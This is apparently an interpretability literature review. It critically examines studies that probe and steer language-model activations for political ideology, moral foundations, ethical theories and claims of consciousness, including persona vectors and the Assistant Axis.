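In their steering experiments, Kim and colleagues added the probes' weights to the outputs of up to 96 attention heads while the models wrote statements on nine issues, such as immigration and gun control. GPT-4o then rated each statement from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. On a sample of 21 statements, its ratings agreed closely with the average rating of ten people, who included Democrats, Republicans and independents. When the researchers steered at least 64 heads, the correlation between the strength of steering and how conservative the text was reached 0.607 in Llama 2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381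 in Vicuna. At strengths outside the range they used, fewer than 40% of the texts were coherent.

All nine issues shifted in the expected direction, although the probes' training prompts had not mentioned any of them. This is evidence that the probes detect something more general than names. But a single rating reflects both a text's position and its vocabulary. In one example of steering to the right, Llama 2 wrote that everyone should be able to marry the person they choose, regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman because the Bible defines it that way. The text sounds conservative but has no consistent position. Steering to the left also made the statements on gun control and climate change much longer.

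Steering changed the model's reasons for a position, which is better evidence of an outlook. Kim and colleagues gave Llama 2 a neutral summary of a pro-nuclear law that Congress passed after the model's training data ended. The model supported the law whether they steered it left or right. When steered left, it emphasised the climate and communities harmed by pollution, and when steered right, it emphasised independence from Russia and China. Across 21 essays about this law, the correlation between steering and rating was 0.479. But the summary mentioned tribal lands and Russian and Chinese fuel, so the model may have picked out the facts that each party usually talks about.

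Steering heads in the first 21 layers of Llama 2 gave a correlation of 0.540, while steering heads in the last 11 layers had almost no effect (−0.022), even though many of those later heads also predicted the voting scores.

Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, used the same kind of direction in three new tasks. In the first, models classified 240 political statements as leaning liberal or conservative. Another model had written the statements in the style of 40 members of Congress. Steering to the left should make a model answer "liberal" more often if it merely makes left-wing vocabulary more likely, but "conservative" more often if it moves the model's own point of view to the left, because more statements would then seem conservative by comparison.

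Llama 2 followed the second pattern. Steering 32 heads strongly to the left made the model label most of the statements conservative, and steering them to the right made it label most of the statements liberal. Qwen 2.5 did the same at four of the five head counts, while Llama 3.1 did the opposite at four of the five. Zhang's stated coding of the answers conflicts with the signs of the published correlations, but the models disagree whichever coding is right. A direction found by the same method thus seems to act like a point of view in one model and like a push towards a label in another.

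In the second task, the models had to say whether a liberal or a conservative would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. The liberal persona chose Biden almost regardless of steering. For the conservative persona, steering to the right made Llama 3.1 choose Trump more often, as expected, but made Llama 2 choose Biden more often, and it had little effect on Qwen. Zhang suggests that votes depend on a different part of the representation, or that training models to give acceptable answers makes them harder to steer. The persona prompt may also have fixed the answer too firmly for steering to change it.

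In the third task, Llama 2 had to rewrite the statements neutrally. Steering to the left added phrases such as "systemic oppression", while steering to the right produced more conservative versions but sometimes made the text incoherent. The probes had not been trained on these tasks, but they had been trained on the names of the members of Congress whose style the statements imitated. Together, the results count against a single direction that governs political judgment in every task.

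Zhang (2026), in a thesis also titled *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, applied a direction derived from text to images in Qwen3-VL, a model that processes both. Members' average scores on their official portraits correlated with their voting scores at 0.54, and their average scores on images they had posted on Twitter correlated at 0.58. Photographs are very different from the text used to derive the direction, but the model may have recognised some of the faces, so the portraits have the same problem as the names.

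Steering also transfers between languages. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) computed steering vectors for the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B by taking the difference between mean activations on 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts in English. They steered the model while it took the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 statements to agree or disagree with. Its answers moved in the intended direction for all 11 wordings of the English prompt, and the same vectors shifted its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

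English vocabulary alone can't explain an effect on Turkish answers. However, steering also led to many more refusals and irrelevant replies in some languages. At the strength used for the main English result, steering left raised the average number from 0.6 to 32.8 in Turkish, and steering right raised it from 2.9 to 25.6 in Romanian. Refusals and irrelevant replies can also shift test scores, so the English results, with at most 1.4 such replies, are the most reliable. They show that the direction works on new questions and wordings, but a direction for party identity could produce the same answers, because the model can predict how each side would respond.

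### Party in the tweets of members of Congress

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, studied politicians' writing instead of their names, using 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between 2016 and 2023. Tam trained a linear probe at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to predict the author's party from the activation for a tweet's last token. At layer 18, the probe's direction separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUROC of 0.945, or 0.935 on tweets outside the training set. When Tam asked the model which party the author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. A probe with an AUROC of 0.935 would be right about 86% of the time if its scores were normally distributed with the same spread in both parties, so the activations contain information that the model's answers don't reflect.

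Tam reports cross-validation but no test on new authors or topics. If the tweets came from about 550 members, each member contributed about 350, and a random split would put tweets by the same people in both the training and test sets. A probe could then do well by recognising an author's favourite hashtags or a subject that one party tweets about more. All the texts are tweets, so the study doesn't test whether the direction works in other kinds of writing.

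The probes did little better than guessing in the first few layers, which Tam takes to contain little more than surface features of the words. Vocabulary could still explain the results in later layers, because the last token's activation contains little information from the rest of the tweet in the earliest layers. A bag-of-words baseline would show how much one can predict from the vocabulary of the whole tweet.

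Tam then steered the model on 150 prompts, mostly the beginnings of sentences about contested issues, by adding a vector 15 to 30% as long as the activation. These are some of the results:

| Prompt | Steered left | Steered right |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would… | Calls it more equitable and effective | Calls it a nightmare for taxpayers and quotes Republican Mo Brooks |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would… | Cites a left-leaning institute on higher wages | Cites a libertarian institute on costs to families |
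| Repealing Obamacare would… | Opposes repeal, quoting Democrat Harry Reid | Opposes repeal, citing medical associations |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be… | Quotes Barack Obama calling it a threat to democracy | Calls it a power grab by Trump, then says a larger court would be constitutional |
| Bernie Sanders represents… | The progressive wing of his party | The radical left |

The first two prompts produced opposite conclusions. On Obamacare, the model reached the same conclusion both ways and changed only its sources and manner. On the Supreme Court, it partly took the wrong sides, since mainly Democrats had proposed adding judges. A direction for a coherent outlook should change the conclusions more consistently than this.

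The model invented quotations and attributed them to real politicians and experts, mostly from the side it was steered towards. Tam could not find any record of these people saying them. As Tam observes, the direction seems to carry information about who speaks for which side. This fits party identity better than a set of principles, because someone can be a conservative without quoting a Republican. Tam describes the patterns through examples, so it is hard to say how common each one was. Comparing them with the results of steering along random directions of the same length would also show whether steering in any direction makes the model more likely to invent sources.

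Steering also changed the model's answers to some prompts that did not mention politics. Its suggestions for where to move in the United States were Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when Tam steered it to the left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when Tam steered it to the right. A question about the American Dream produced a text about the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates under left steering and an episode of a conservative radio show under right steering. Answers to questions about cars and home energy were similar in both directions.

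Tam concludes that the direction acts selectively on culturally loaded subjects. That is true of these examples, but no political principle implies that one should live in Portland. The recommendation follows from knowing where people of each party tend to live, so it is evidence that the direction represents a collection of traits that correlate with party.

Tam removed the direction by setting each activation's component along it to zero. The description of Bernie Sanders became neutral, but the model still wrote that Medicare for All would be "a step back for patient care" and that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis. Tam suggests that the model's political leanings may be spread across its weights, that the direction may be only one of several, or that later layers may restore what the intervention removed.

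A simpler possibility is that zero is not the neutral point. In the first section's example, the midpoint between realist and anti-realist texts was 3.3, so setting the position to zero would have moved every text to the anti-realist side. Tam could test this by moving each activation to the midpoint between the two parties.

To find out what the direction consists of, Tam trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features. It had 32,768 features and could use at most 64 for each activation. At layer 18, a probe on these features reached an AUROC of 0.911, so they preserved most of the information about party. Five of the ten features with the most weight resembled political talking points. One responded to attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration, censorship and energy, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all Republican. Another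 responded to voting rights, and its top 30 tweets were all Democratic. A less partisan feature responded to heated language from both parties.

The probe's direction looks like a combination of separate topics, although a sparse autoencoder is designed to find narrow features and could also split a general direction into topics. Researchers could test this by leaving a talking point such as voting rights out of the training data and checking whether the probe still separates the parties on it.

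Tam goes further and argues that models tailor their answers to a user's inferred politics. The experiments don't test this, because the direction came from politicians' tweets and Tam added it to the model directly. The results show that the model encodes signs of an author's party and that the direction can influence what the model writes, but not that a user's apparent party activates the direction in an ordinary conversation.

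### Does politics have one dimension or several?

The difference between the mean activations for Republican and Democratic tweets at layer 18 had an AUROC of 0.715, compared with 0.945 for the probe. Tam infers from this gap that the model represents party in several dimensions, but a signal in one dimension can produce the same gap if the noise is larger in some directions than in others.

Suppose that the average Republican activation differs from the average Democratic one by 2 along each of two coordinates, so the mean difference is (2, 2). Within each party, the activations have a standard deviation of 4.9 along the first coordinate and 0.9 along the second, with no correlation between them. If the noise is normally distributed, the AUROC along any direction is

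Φ( gap / (√2 × spread) )

where the gap is the distance between the party averages along that direction, the spread is the standard deviation within a party, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The linear discriminant divides each coordinate of the mean difference by its variance, which gives (2/24.01, 2/0.81):

| Direction | Gap | Spread | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (2, 2) | 2.83 | 3.52 | 0.715 |
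| Linear discriminant, (0.083, 2.47) | 2.07 | 0.91 | 0.945 |

These two numbers match Tam's, although the example has only one political signal, which shifts every Republican text in the same way. The discriminant does better because it gives almost no weight to the noisy coordinate. In real tweets, that coordinate might reflect whether the last token is a full stop or part of a link or hashtag. Sadeghi and Becker found similar gaps for truthfulness and sentiment.

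The model may still represent politics in several dimensions, but a comparison between two parties can't show it, since two groups have only one mean difference. A researcher needs labels for positions that can vary separately. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, divided politics into four axes:

- **Economic:** equality or markets.
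- **Diplomatic:** global cooperation or the nation.
- **Civil:** liberty or authority.
- **Social:** progress or tradition.

In one study, researchers collected 970 news headlines and had GPT-4o write a left-wing and a right-wing statement about each. This keeps the topic the same on both sides, unlike in Tam's tweets. They then computed directions for each axis in eight models with one to eight billion parameters.

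Hu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing position, had a correlation of 0.85 at layer 8 with the direction for civil authority, which they classed as right-wing, and −0.17 at layer 28. They conclude that the model confuses left and right in its early layers and separates them later. However, they computed these directions by finding the main axis of variation in the differences between left-wing and right-wing statements, a method that classified statements only slightly better than guessing in several of the models. If the main variation at layer 8 is in style, the two directions could be similar without the model representing equality and authority as related.

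Probes performed much better, with average accuracies of 92 to 96% across the eight models. A single left–right probe also did well on statements from the same dataset, but its accuracy fell on statements based on a political questionnaire and a media-bias quiz, while the separate probes remained accurate. This is the best evidence in these studies that a single left–right direction loses political information, because the test statements came from different sources than the training data.

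Hu and colleagues' results also bear on Tam's inference, because the probe often did much better than the mean difference even within a single axis. On the diplomatic axis in Gemma 1B, the probe was 96% accurate and the mean difference was 51% accurate. Part of that gap arises because Hu and colleagues classified statements by whether their position along the mean difference was above or below zero, which may be far from the midpoint. In Llama 3 8B, the accuracies on the same axis were 99% and 98%. The size of the gap therefore depends on the model and the method, so it is a poor guide to how many dimensions politics has.

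When Hu and colleagues steered Mistral 7B to the right along the economic direction, it became more negative about higher taxes on the rich, as expected if the direction represents a political position. Asked about inheritance, it replied "That's absolutely right!" and praised the practice, and stronger steering reduced the answer to a string of words such as "agree" and "support". The direction may therefore include a general tendency to agree, but that can't be the whole explanation, since it would have made the model more positive about taxing the rich as well.

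The study's choice of subjects also weakens its claim to have separated the axes. Abortion and gun control appear only under the civil axis, and taxes only under the economic one, so the axes could have different directions simply because they cover different subjects. GPT-4o wrote all the training statements from lists of keywords, so the study did not meaningfully test whether its probes work on new authors, and a probe could rely on the keywords.

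A researcher could separate the concepts from the subjects by using texts that express every combination of economic and civil views on the same subject. On drug policy, the four positions could be legal drugs sold by private companies, legal drugs sold by a state monopoly, a ban enforced by private contractors, and a ban with publicly funded treatment. If the model represents the two axes separately, the economic probe should group the first and third positions, and the civil probe should group the first and second. A direction that tracks only American party identity would place the second and third less reliably, because neither party usually holds either position.

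## What have studies of moral and metaphysical views found?

Researchers who look for directions for moral and metaphysical views have to create contrasting examples themselves, because there is no record of who is a utilitarian or who thinks that fish are conscious comparable to the public votes of members of Congress. They usually have a language model write the texts or give a model opposing instructions, so the direction can easily reflect differences in wording as well as in the views. Moral views add another complication, because steering can change the verdict on a case, the reasons for it, or both.

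### Directions for six moral concerns

One version of Moral Foundations Theory has six categories of moral concern: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Psychologists who work with it call the first three "individualizing", because they protect individuals, and the last three "binding", because they hold groups together. None of the six is an ethical theory, so a direction for care does not represent utilitarianism or Kantian ethics. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both care about harm and fairness and still disagree about killing one patient to save five.

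Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate linear probe for each moral concern on three language models from the research institute Ai2. The data for each probe were 40 pairs of sentences written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. One sentence in each pair raised the concern, and the other was neutral but similar in length, structure and topic. Every probe reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer of the main model, OLMo-2 1B, but each was tested on only 16 sentences.

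The angles between the six directions are more informative. In a middle layer, the directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26. The average would be close to 1 if the model only distinguished moral from non-moral text, and close to 0 if it represented the concerns as unrelated. Reblitz-Richardson also built directions in the same way for six non-moral concepts, including sentiment, tense and register, and their similarities averaged only 0.013.

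A simple model shows what 0.26 means. Suppose that each direction combines a part m that all six share with a part eᵢ of its own, and that all these parts have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another:

direction for concern i = √c · m + √(1 − c) · eᵢ

The cosine similarity between any two directions is then c, so about a quarter of each direction's squared length is common to all six, and the rest is specific to one concern.

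The six moral probes may have similar directions because they all pick up emotion rather than morality, since sentences about cruelty or betrayal are usually more emotional than their neutral partners. Sentiment was only one of the six non-moral concepts, so that set could not show what several emotional contrasts have in common. Reblitz-Richardson describes the control that would settle this, a set of emotional but non-moral contrasts, but did not run it. Similarity also depends on the choice of neutral sentences. Six non-moral concepts had an average similarity of 0.53 when they shared one set of 40 neutral sentences instead of each having its own matched ones.

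Each probe had 2,049 adjustable numbers but only 32 pairs of training sentences. Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes on random samples of those pairs and got similar directions from the seventh layer onwards, with cosine similarities of about 0.8 or more, though the samples all came from the same sentences. A harder test used 30 short scenarios that other researchers had written and tested on people. In OLMo-2 7B, directions for the same concern from the two datasets had cosine similarities of only 0.07 to 0.21, while directions for different concerns within the new dataset averaged at least 0.42 in every layer. Directions were thus more similar when they shared a dataset than when they shared a concern. Some of this gap is noise, since each new direction came from five scenarios, and some arises because the new directions all used the same neutral texts.

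The directions did not fall into the individualizing and binding groups. In the middle layer, the average similarity was 0.265 between concerns in the same group and 0.260 between concerns in different groups. This is weak evidence against the grouping, because six concerns can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways. Even if the predicted grouping had fitted best, the p-value would have been 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The lowest p-value in the main model was 0.40.

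Even a stronger test would not have shown much about stances. The concerns in each of the two groups belong together because the same people tend to find them important, whereas the probes detect which concern a sentence raises. A model could represent conservatives as people who value loyalty, authority and sanctity without representing sentences about loyalty and sanctity as similar.

Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on 300 short dilemmas, 20 for each pair of concerns. In one, care conflicts with authority when a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more of agony. The directions for each dilemma's two concerns define a plane. On average, 11.8% of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in that plane, compared with 4.4% in the planes of unrelated concerns. These figures come from the best layer for each dilemma, and the averages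 over all layers were 9.1% and 3.9%.

The dilemma directions are therefore partly composed of the directions for the concerns involved, but most of each one is something else. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the rest represents the conflict itself. It may instead represent register, since the dilemmas are very short stories and the original sentences are plain statements. Reblitz-Richardson attributes much of the separation between the two sets of directions to this difference. The dilemma probes also only had to distinguish dilemmas from neutral text, so they could succeed without detecting any conflict. A better test would compare each dilemma with a story in which the same two concerns favor the same act.

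On the stories, the six original directions still gave the moral text a higher score than its neutral partner in more than 90% of pairs. However, the scores had shifted overall, so the original cut-off no longer worked, and the authority and loyalty probes classified the stories little better than chance. Researchers who test a stance probe in a new register should therefore check how it ranks texts as well as how it classifies them.

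### Verdicts and reasons

Steering experiments on ethical theories began with small models. *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models* (Tlaie, 2024) used two prompts, one saying that only duties matter in a moral decision and the other that only consequences do. Its method, SARA, made the activations of Google's Gemma 2B more like those for one prompt and less like those for the other. SARA adjusted each neuron according to how similar its activity already was to its activity under the two prompts, rather than adding one fixed direction.

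Tlaie steered a language model's answers to a dilemma about whether to report a parent who has committed a crime. In the published example, the model decided to report the parent whether Tlaie steered it toward duties or toward consequences, but it gave more weight to the intended one. Across repeated runs at all 18 layers, steering led two other language models to classify more of the answers as belonging to the intended school of ethics.

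A Kantian and a utilitarian could both decide to report the parent, so the unchanged verdict is not evidence against the method. But the experiment can't show that the model applied either theory, because the steering prompts contained the words "duties" and "consequences", and a model that merely used those words more often would probably have received the same classifications. Xu and Sun's later study also did not score the verdicts.

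Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, in *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested whether a moral direction affects answers outside moral philosophy. They extracted a direction contrasting deontology (duty-based theories such as Kant's) with consequentialism. In Mistral 7B, steering along it changed a stance score on moral scenarios in the predicted direction (a slope of −0.50 per scenario, p = 0.011), but had no comparable effect on two political questionnaires, one of them a German voter-advice quiz. In Gemma 2 9B, steering did not work even on the moral scenarios.

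The moral score could have moved because the verdicts changed or because the reasons did, and the questionnaires record only answers. The lack of transfer is evidence that the direction does not affect judgment in general, but fairly weak evidence, because consequentialism doesn't imply a position on most policies without further beliefs about their effects. Two consequentialists can disagree about a minimum wage if only one of them thinks it reduces employment. Questions that state the consequences would be a fairer test.

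Hollbeck and colleagues had more success changing Mistral's political answers with emotions. Directions for positive emotions moved its answers on individual policies to the left, and those for negative emotions moved them to the right. But the quiz's ranking of parties stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions. If steering towards a moral theory shifts a model's policy answers, researchers therefore have to check whether the steering also changed the emotional tone.

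Only a few experiments have measured verdicts directly. In *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, Liga and Yu (2025) used 284 pairs of unfinished sentences such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and "Lying to save face is morally". They recorded whether Llama 3 8B was more likely to continue with a permissive word, such as "acceptable", or a restrictive one, such as "wrong". For each pair, they took the difference between the model's activations on the two sentences and added it to the activations for one of them.

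At the best strength, steering counted as successful on 57 sentences, or 20.1%. Steering succeeded if it shifted the log-odds of a permissive word by more than 0.078, even if the verdict stayed the same. A shift of that size would move an evenly divided model from 50% to about 52%. Liga and Yu chose the strength using the same pairs they reported results on, so the success rate may be too high.

Every pair had its own direction, which is a larger problem for finding a stance. Adding the difference between "to save lives" and "to save face" may make the model respond as if the lie had a different purpose, rather than judge the same lie more strictly or leniently. To represent permissiveness, a direction derived from some cases would have to work on others. Liga and Yu note that they did not test whether a model justifies its verdict by duties or by consequences.

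In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) computed a general direction for each of five moral foundations, leaving out liberty. Gemini 3 Pro wrote short scenes with a virtuous ending and an immoral one, and each direction was the mean difference in activations between the two. In one scene at an animal shelter, the narrator shows compassion by volunteering or apathy by ignoring the animals. GPT-5 judged more than 85% of Llama 3.1's continuations virtuous when the model was steered strongly towards virtue, and less than 20% when it was steered strongly the other way. In one continuation steered towards virtue, a girl picked up a bird to help it after it fell from a tree.

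These outputs contain no verdicts or reasons. They show that the directions can change how characters behave, but a model can write different behaviour without changing its own judgment of that behaviour. The directions may also reflect vocabulary, because the instructions to Gemini required at least one of the two endings to include a word from a published list of moral terms.

Chinese versions of the scenes provided a partial check. Probes for degradation, the violation of sanctity, that were trained in one language worked well in the other, which English words alone can't explain. Probes for cheating, loyalty and subversion transferred poorly in both directions, and those for several other categories transferred much better in one direction than in the other.

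Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their directions don't cover utilitarianism or deontology. In one of their examples, a son kills the scammer who stole his mother's savings, which is loyal to his family but harmful to the scammer. Ethical theories disagree about whether loyalty or avoiding harm should take priority in such cases, and pushing the model towards virtue in general does not settle this.

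### A direction for claiming to be conscious

The most detailed study of a metaphysical view is *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026). It used 3,096 questions and answers in which an AI either affirms or denies that it is conscious. In a typical affirmation, the AI says there is something it is like to think through a difficult prompt. In a typical denial, it says that as a large language model it is not sentient. The researchers computed the mean difference in activations between the two kinds of text in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, then added it to each model's activations at one layer while the model answered other questions.

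They considered only layers and strengths at which the direction separated affirmations from denials with at least 95% accuracy on held-out texts and raised the models' ratings of their own consciousness by 2 to 7 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Among these settings, they favoured those with the largest effect, as long as accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed within 4 percentage points of normal. Because the settings were chosen to produce a large rise in the models' claims about themselves, the new information is in how their other answers changed.

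Kim and colleagues asked how far various things have minds, emotions, intentions, consciousness or free will, using a modified psychological questionnaire about anthropomorphism. They had also put most of these questions to 500 Americans in 2023. The table shows the average ratings from 0 to 10:

| Subject of the questions | Before steering | After steering | Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 7.04 | Not asked |
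| Chatbots | 2.41 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Cars, televisions and other technology | 1.88 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Mountains, the wind and other natural things | 2.26 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.11 | Not asked |

Steering brought the models' ratings of animals closer to the Americans' answers, from 2.2 points too low to 1.3 points too high. It moved the ratings of everything else the Americans rated (chatbots, technology and natural things) further away, from within 0.2 points of their answers to between 4.4 and 5.0 points too high. Americans do not think that cars have free will, for example, so the paper's title, which describes the steering as restoring human beliefs, fits only the results for animals.

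The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Before steering, Llama 3 8B rated technology at 4.84 and Gemma 2 9B rated it at 0.01. Steering raised these ratings to 7.14 and 6.02.

Belief in 13 supernatural or disputed things, such as ghosts, werewolves and crystal healing, rose from 1.20 to 2.11 on a scale where 0 means "definitely does not exist" and 3 means "definitely does exist". Belief in God rose less, from 4.58 to 5.01 on a six-point scale, and in Gemma 2 2B it stayed at 5.00. Weakening the effects of safety training moved most of these answers in the same direction, but by a smaller amount.

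Kim and colleagues then gave the models 95 questions on religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. On a scale from −1 for no to +1 for yes, the models' average answer on life after death rose from −0.73 to +0.53, compared with +0.61 among Americans. The models also reported more control over their lives, with the average rising from +0.10 to +0.46, compared with +0.54 among Americans. The KL divergence between the Americans' distribution of answers and the models' fell in all five areas, by an average of 0.83.

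A lower KL divergence does not always mean that a model has moved towards the human opinion. Suppose 70% of people answer yes to a question and a model gives yes a probability of 99%. The divergence is then

0.7 · ln(0.7 / 0.99) + 0.3 · ln(0.3 / 0.01) ≈ 0.78

If steering made the model choose at random, with a 50% probability for each answer, the divergence would fall to 0.08. This would count as an improvement of 0.70, even though the model had moved away from the majority's answer and become less informative. The examples above show that some answers did move toward the human ones, but steering along random directions would show how much of the overall figure comes from making the models less certain.

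The models' scores on reasoning tests changed less than their ratings. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 2.1 percentage points, although MMLU had been used to select the steering strength. Two other tests measured theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Accuracy fell by 4.3 points on one of them, which could have been chance. On the other, which involves chains of beliefs about where objects are, it fell by 6.8 points from 40.5%, a statistically significant drop. According to the main text, steering had no effect on theory-of-mind performance, but the supplementary results show that it had some.

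### What could explain the broader shift?

Kim and colleagues favour the idea that a model's claims about its own mind are linked to its claims about other minds. Such a link would not be surprising in a model trained on human writing. Among professional philosophers, for example, belief in God goes with denying that the mind is physical. But the direction may also represent a general readiness to affirm things, because affirmation was part of what separated the two sets of texts. It may also represent a more human persona, since the denials often mention being a language model and the affirmations sound more like a person. The main results fit these explanations to different degrees:

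| Result | Linked view of minds | Readiness to affirm | More human persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of animals rise to 7.54 | Expected | Expected | Expected, but only to about 6 |
| Ratings of technology rise to 6.82 | Expected only if the view extends to cars | Expected | Not expected |
| Belief in crystal healing rises | Not expected | Expected | Some rise possible |
| Ratings of humans stay near 7 | Expected | Expected if answers settle near 7 | Expected |
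| Accuracy on facts in a story hardly changes | Expected | Expected only if the tendency is weak when the story gives the answer | Expected |

After steering, the average ratings were very similar across subjects. All were within 0.2 points of 7 except the average for animals, which was about half a point away. The averages for the 13 supernatural questions also converged. Before steering, they ranged from 0.84 for vampires to 1.82 for hypnotism. Afterwards, they all lay between 2.05 and 2.16, close to "probably does exist".

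After steering, Gemma 2 2B rated the minds of humans at 6.79, below those of technology at 7.14 and natural things at 7.36. These ratings are hard to describe as a coherent view of minds, which should preserve more of the differences between kinds of things. Even someone who thinks all matter is conscious can consistently deny that a car has free will or that a television has emotions. Belief in the Loch Ness monster and crystal healing also rose by at least 0.8 points, though neither has much to do with whether chatbots are conscious.

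The same pattern may explain why the ratings of humans did not rise. They started at 7.00 out of 10, so they had room to rise, but they would change little if steering moves answers towards about 7. In Gemma 2 9B, the rating fell from 7.72 to 6.84, which fits this explanation. It rose from 6.91 to 7.58 in Llama 3 8B and from 6.64 to 6.79 in Gemma 2 2B, so 7 is not a strict limit. The average change is also uncertain, because only three questions were about humans. Kim and colleagues' supplementary estimate is −0.04 (95% confidence interval −1.22 to 1.14). The flat result is therefore poor evidence that steering affects only non-human minds.

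The models' ratings of chatbots, technology and natural things ended up furthest above the American averages. Kim and colleagues also interpret the high ratings of chatbots and technology as a bias towards things that resemble the model, and so as a sign that the models process information about themselves. However, wind and mountains don't resemble a language model. Americans rate all three groups at around 2, so moving every answer to 7 would produce this result without any bias.

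Some evidence counts against a general tendency to say yes. Kim and colleagues asked 70 true-or-false questions about the facts of short stories, such as whether one character told another to go to the personnel department. Accuracy changed by only half a percentage point from 87.6%. If the models had strongly tended to call every statement true, they would have been wrong about many of the false ones. The result rules out a crude yes bias when the text settles the answer, but a model may still be easier to push toward yes on questions where it is uncertain, such as whether the ocean is conscious.

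The survey provides another useful control because some of its statements express pessimism or low self-esteem, such as "I hardly ever expect things to go my way". If steering only made the model agree more, it would also agree more with these statements and look less hopeful. Kim and colleagues say that steering moved responses in a positive direction across all items. If that includes the negatively worded ones, more agreement can't be the whole explanation, and the direction may also make answers more cheerful. Results for positively and negatively worded statements should be analyzed separately.

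The persona explanation fits the survey answers best. Most people say they have some control over their lives, and many Americans believe in God and an afterlife, so a model that answered more like a person would move towards these views. The explanation fits the ratings of cars and televisions poorly, because ordinary people rate those low. A model with a human persona should also rate itself differently from chatbots, but the steered models rated themselves at 7.04 and chatbots at 6.95. The persona might instead be a spiritual writer or a conscious machine from fiction. Kim and colleagues assigned no role, but this remains possible because Lampinen and colleagues showed, using a scripted debate, that a role can change how a model represents claims about its own consciousness.

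The reported controls do not distinguish between the three explanations. The direction separates affirmations from denials in held-out texts with high accuracy, but any of the three would allow this. The researchers also wrote control questions about physical properties of the same subjects, such as whether a robot is durable, but used them only to compare angles between directions. They did not test whether steering raised the ratings on these questions. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that the models' claims about themselves cause the other changes.

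A better direction would come from texts in which affirming consciousness sometimes requires saying no. An AI that claims to be conscious would answer no to "Are you just a program with no inner life?", and one that denies it would answer yes. If half the questions were worded this way, "yes" would no longer distinguish the two classes. Both kinds of answer should also mention being a language model equally often, so that the direction does not simply separate people from machines.

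The questions used during steering should vary in the same way. If the direction represents a linked view of minds, steering should raise the answer to "To what extent do cows have feelings?" and lower the answer to "To what extent do cows lack feelings?" If it instead makes the model more ready to affirm things, steering would raise both answers, along with answers to questions such as how edible a television is. To test for a human persona, a researcher could ask the model whether it has eaten breakfast or grown up in a family, since an AI can claim to be conscious without claiming either.

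## Could a worldview be encoded as something other than one direction?

The directions in the last two sections mixed outlook with party identity, wording or a readiness to agree. Better datasets might produce cleaner directions, but a worldview may not have its own direction if worldviews differ in the relationships they draw among many concepts. Experiments with persona prompts test this most directly, because one sentence can make a model answer from a whole outlook. These experiments show how models imitate an outlook, but not which outlook a model relies on by default.

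### The best case for a single direction

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as directions for character traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Each vector is the mean difference between activations on examples that show the trait and examples that show its opposite. *What Can We Actually Steer?* followed this method with 200 examples for each behaviour. Chen and colleagues showed that the vectors can reveal when further training has changed a model's character, and proposed steering with them during training to prevent such changes.

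*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) extended the method from traits to whole characters. Three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters played 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost, and answered 240 questions under each of five prompts per role. The researchers averaged the activations over the responses that fitted each role, then used principal component analysis to find the main ways these averages differed.

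Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variance among the roles. The first component was almost the same in all three models. Characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans were at one end, and reviewers and consultants were at the other. The models' default assistant was very close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average over all the roles, which gave a direction similar to the first component.

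When told to act as an economist, Qwen 3 32B normally still described itself as a language model. When it was also steered along this axis, away from the assistant, it said it had been born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a harmful persona. Preventing activations from moving too far from the assistant's end of the axis cut harmful answers by nearly 60%, without reducing performance on four tests of ability.

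This is good evidence that one direction affects how firmly a model stays in its default character, but we can learn much less from it about what a character believes. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. In two of the models, the second component ran from collective characters (swarms and hives) to individual ones (teenagers and procrastinators), so it does not appear to be a political dimension.

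The method also could not have detected a change in how concepts relate. It averages all of a character's answers into one point per role, so it can record only a displacement between two roles. If "tax" lay nearer to "theft" for a libertarian character than for a socialist one, averaging would remove most of that difference. Lu and colleagues themselves think it is probably a mistake to assume that the assistant persona corresponds to a linear direction.

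*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) reports that persona prompts substantially changed how a classifier labelled the empathy in a model's responses, but the change in activations was only weakly aligned with the direction found for that kind of empathy. The prompts therefore had an effect that the direction did not capture, although that effect could have been a change of style.

### Personas that change how concepts relate

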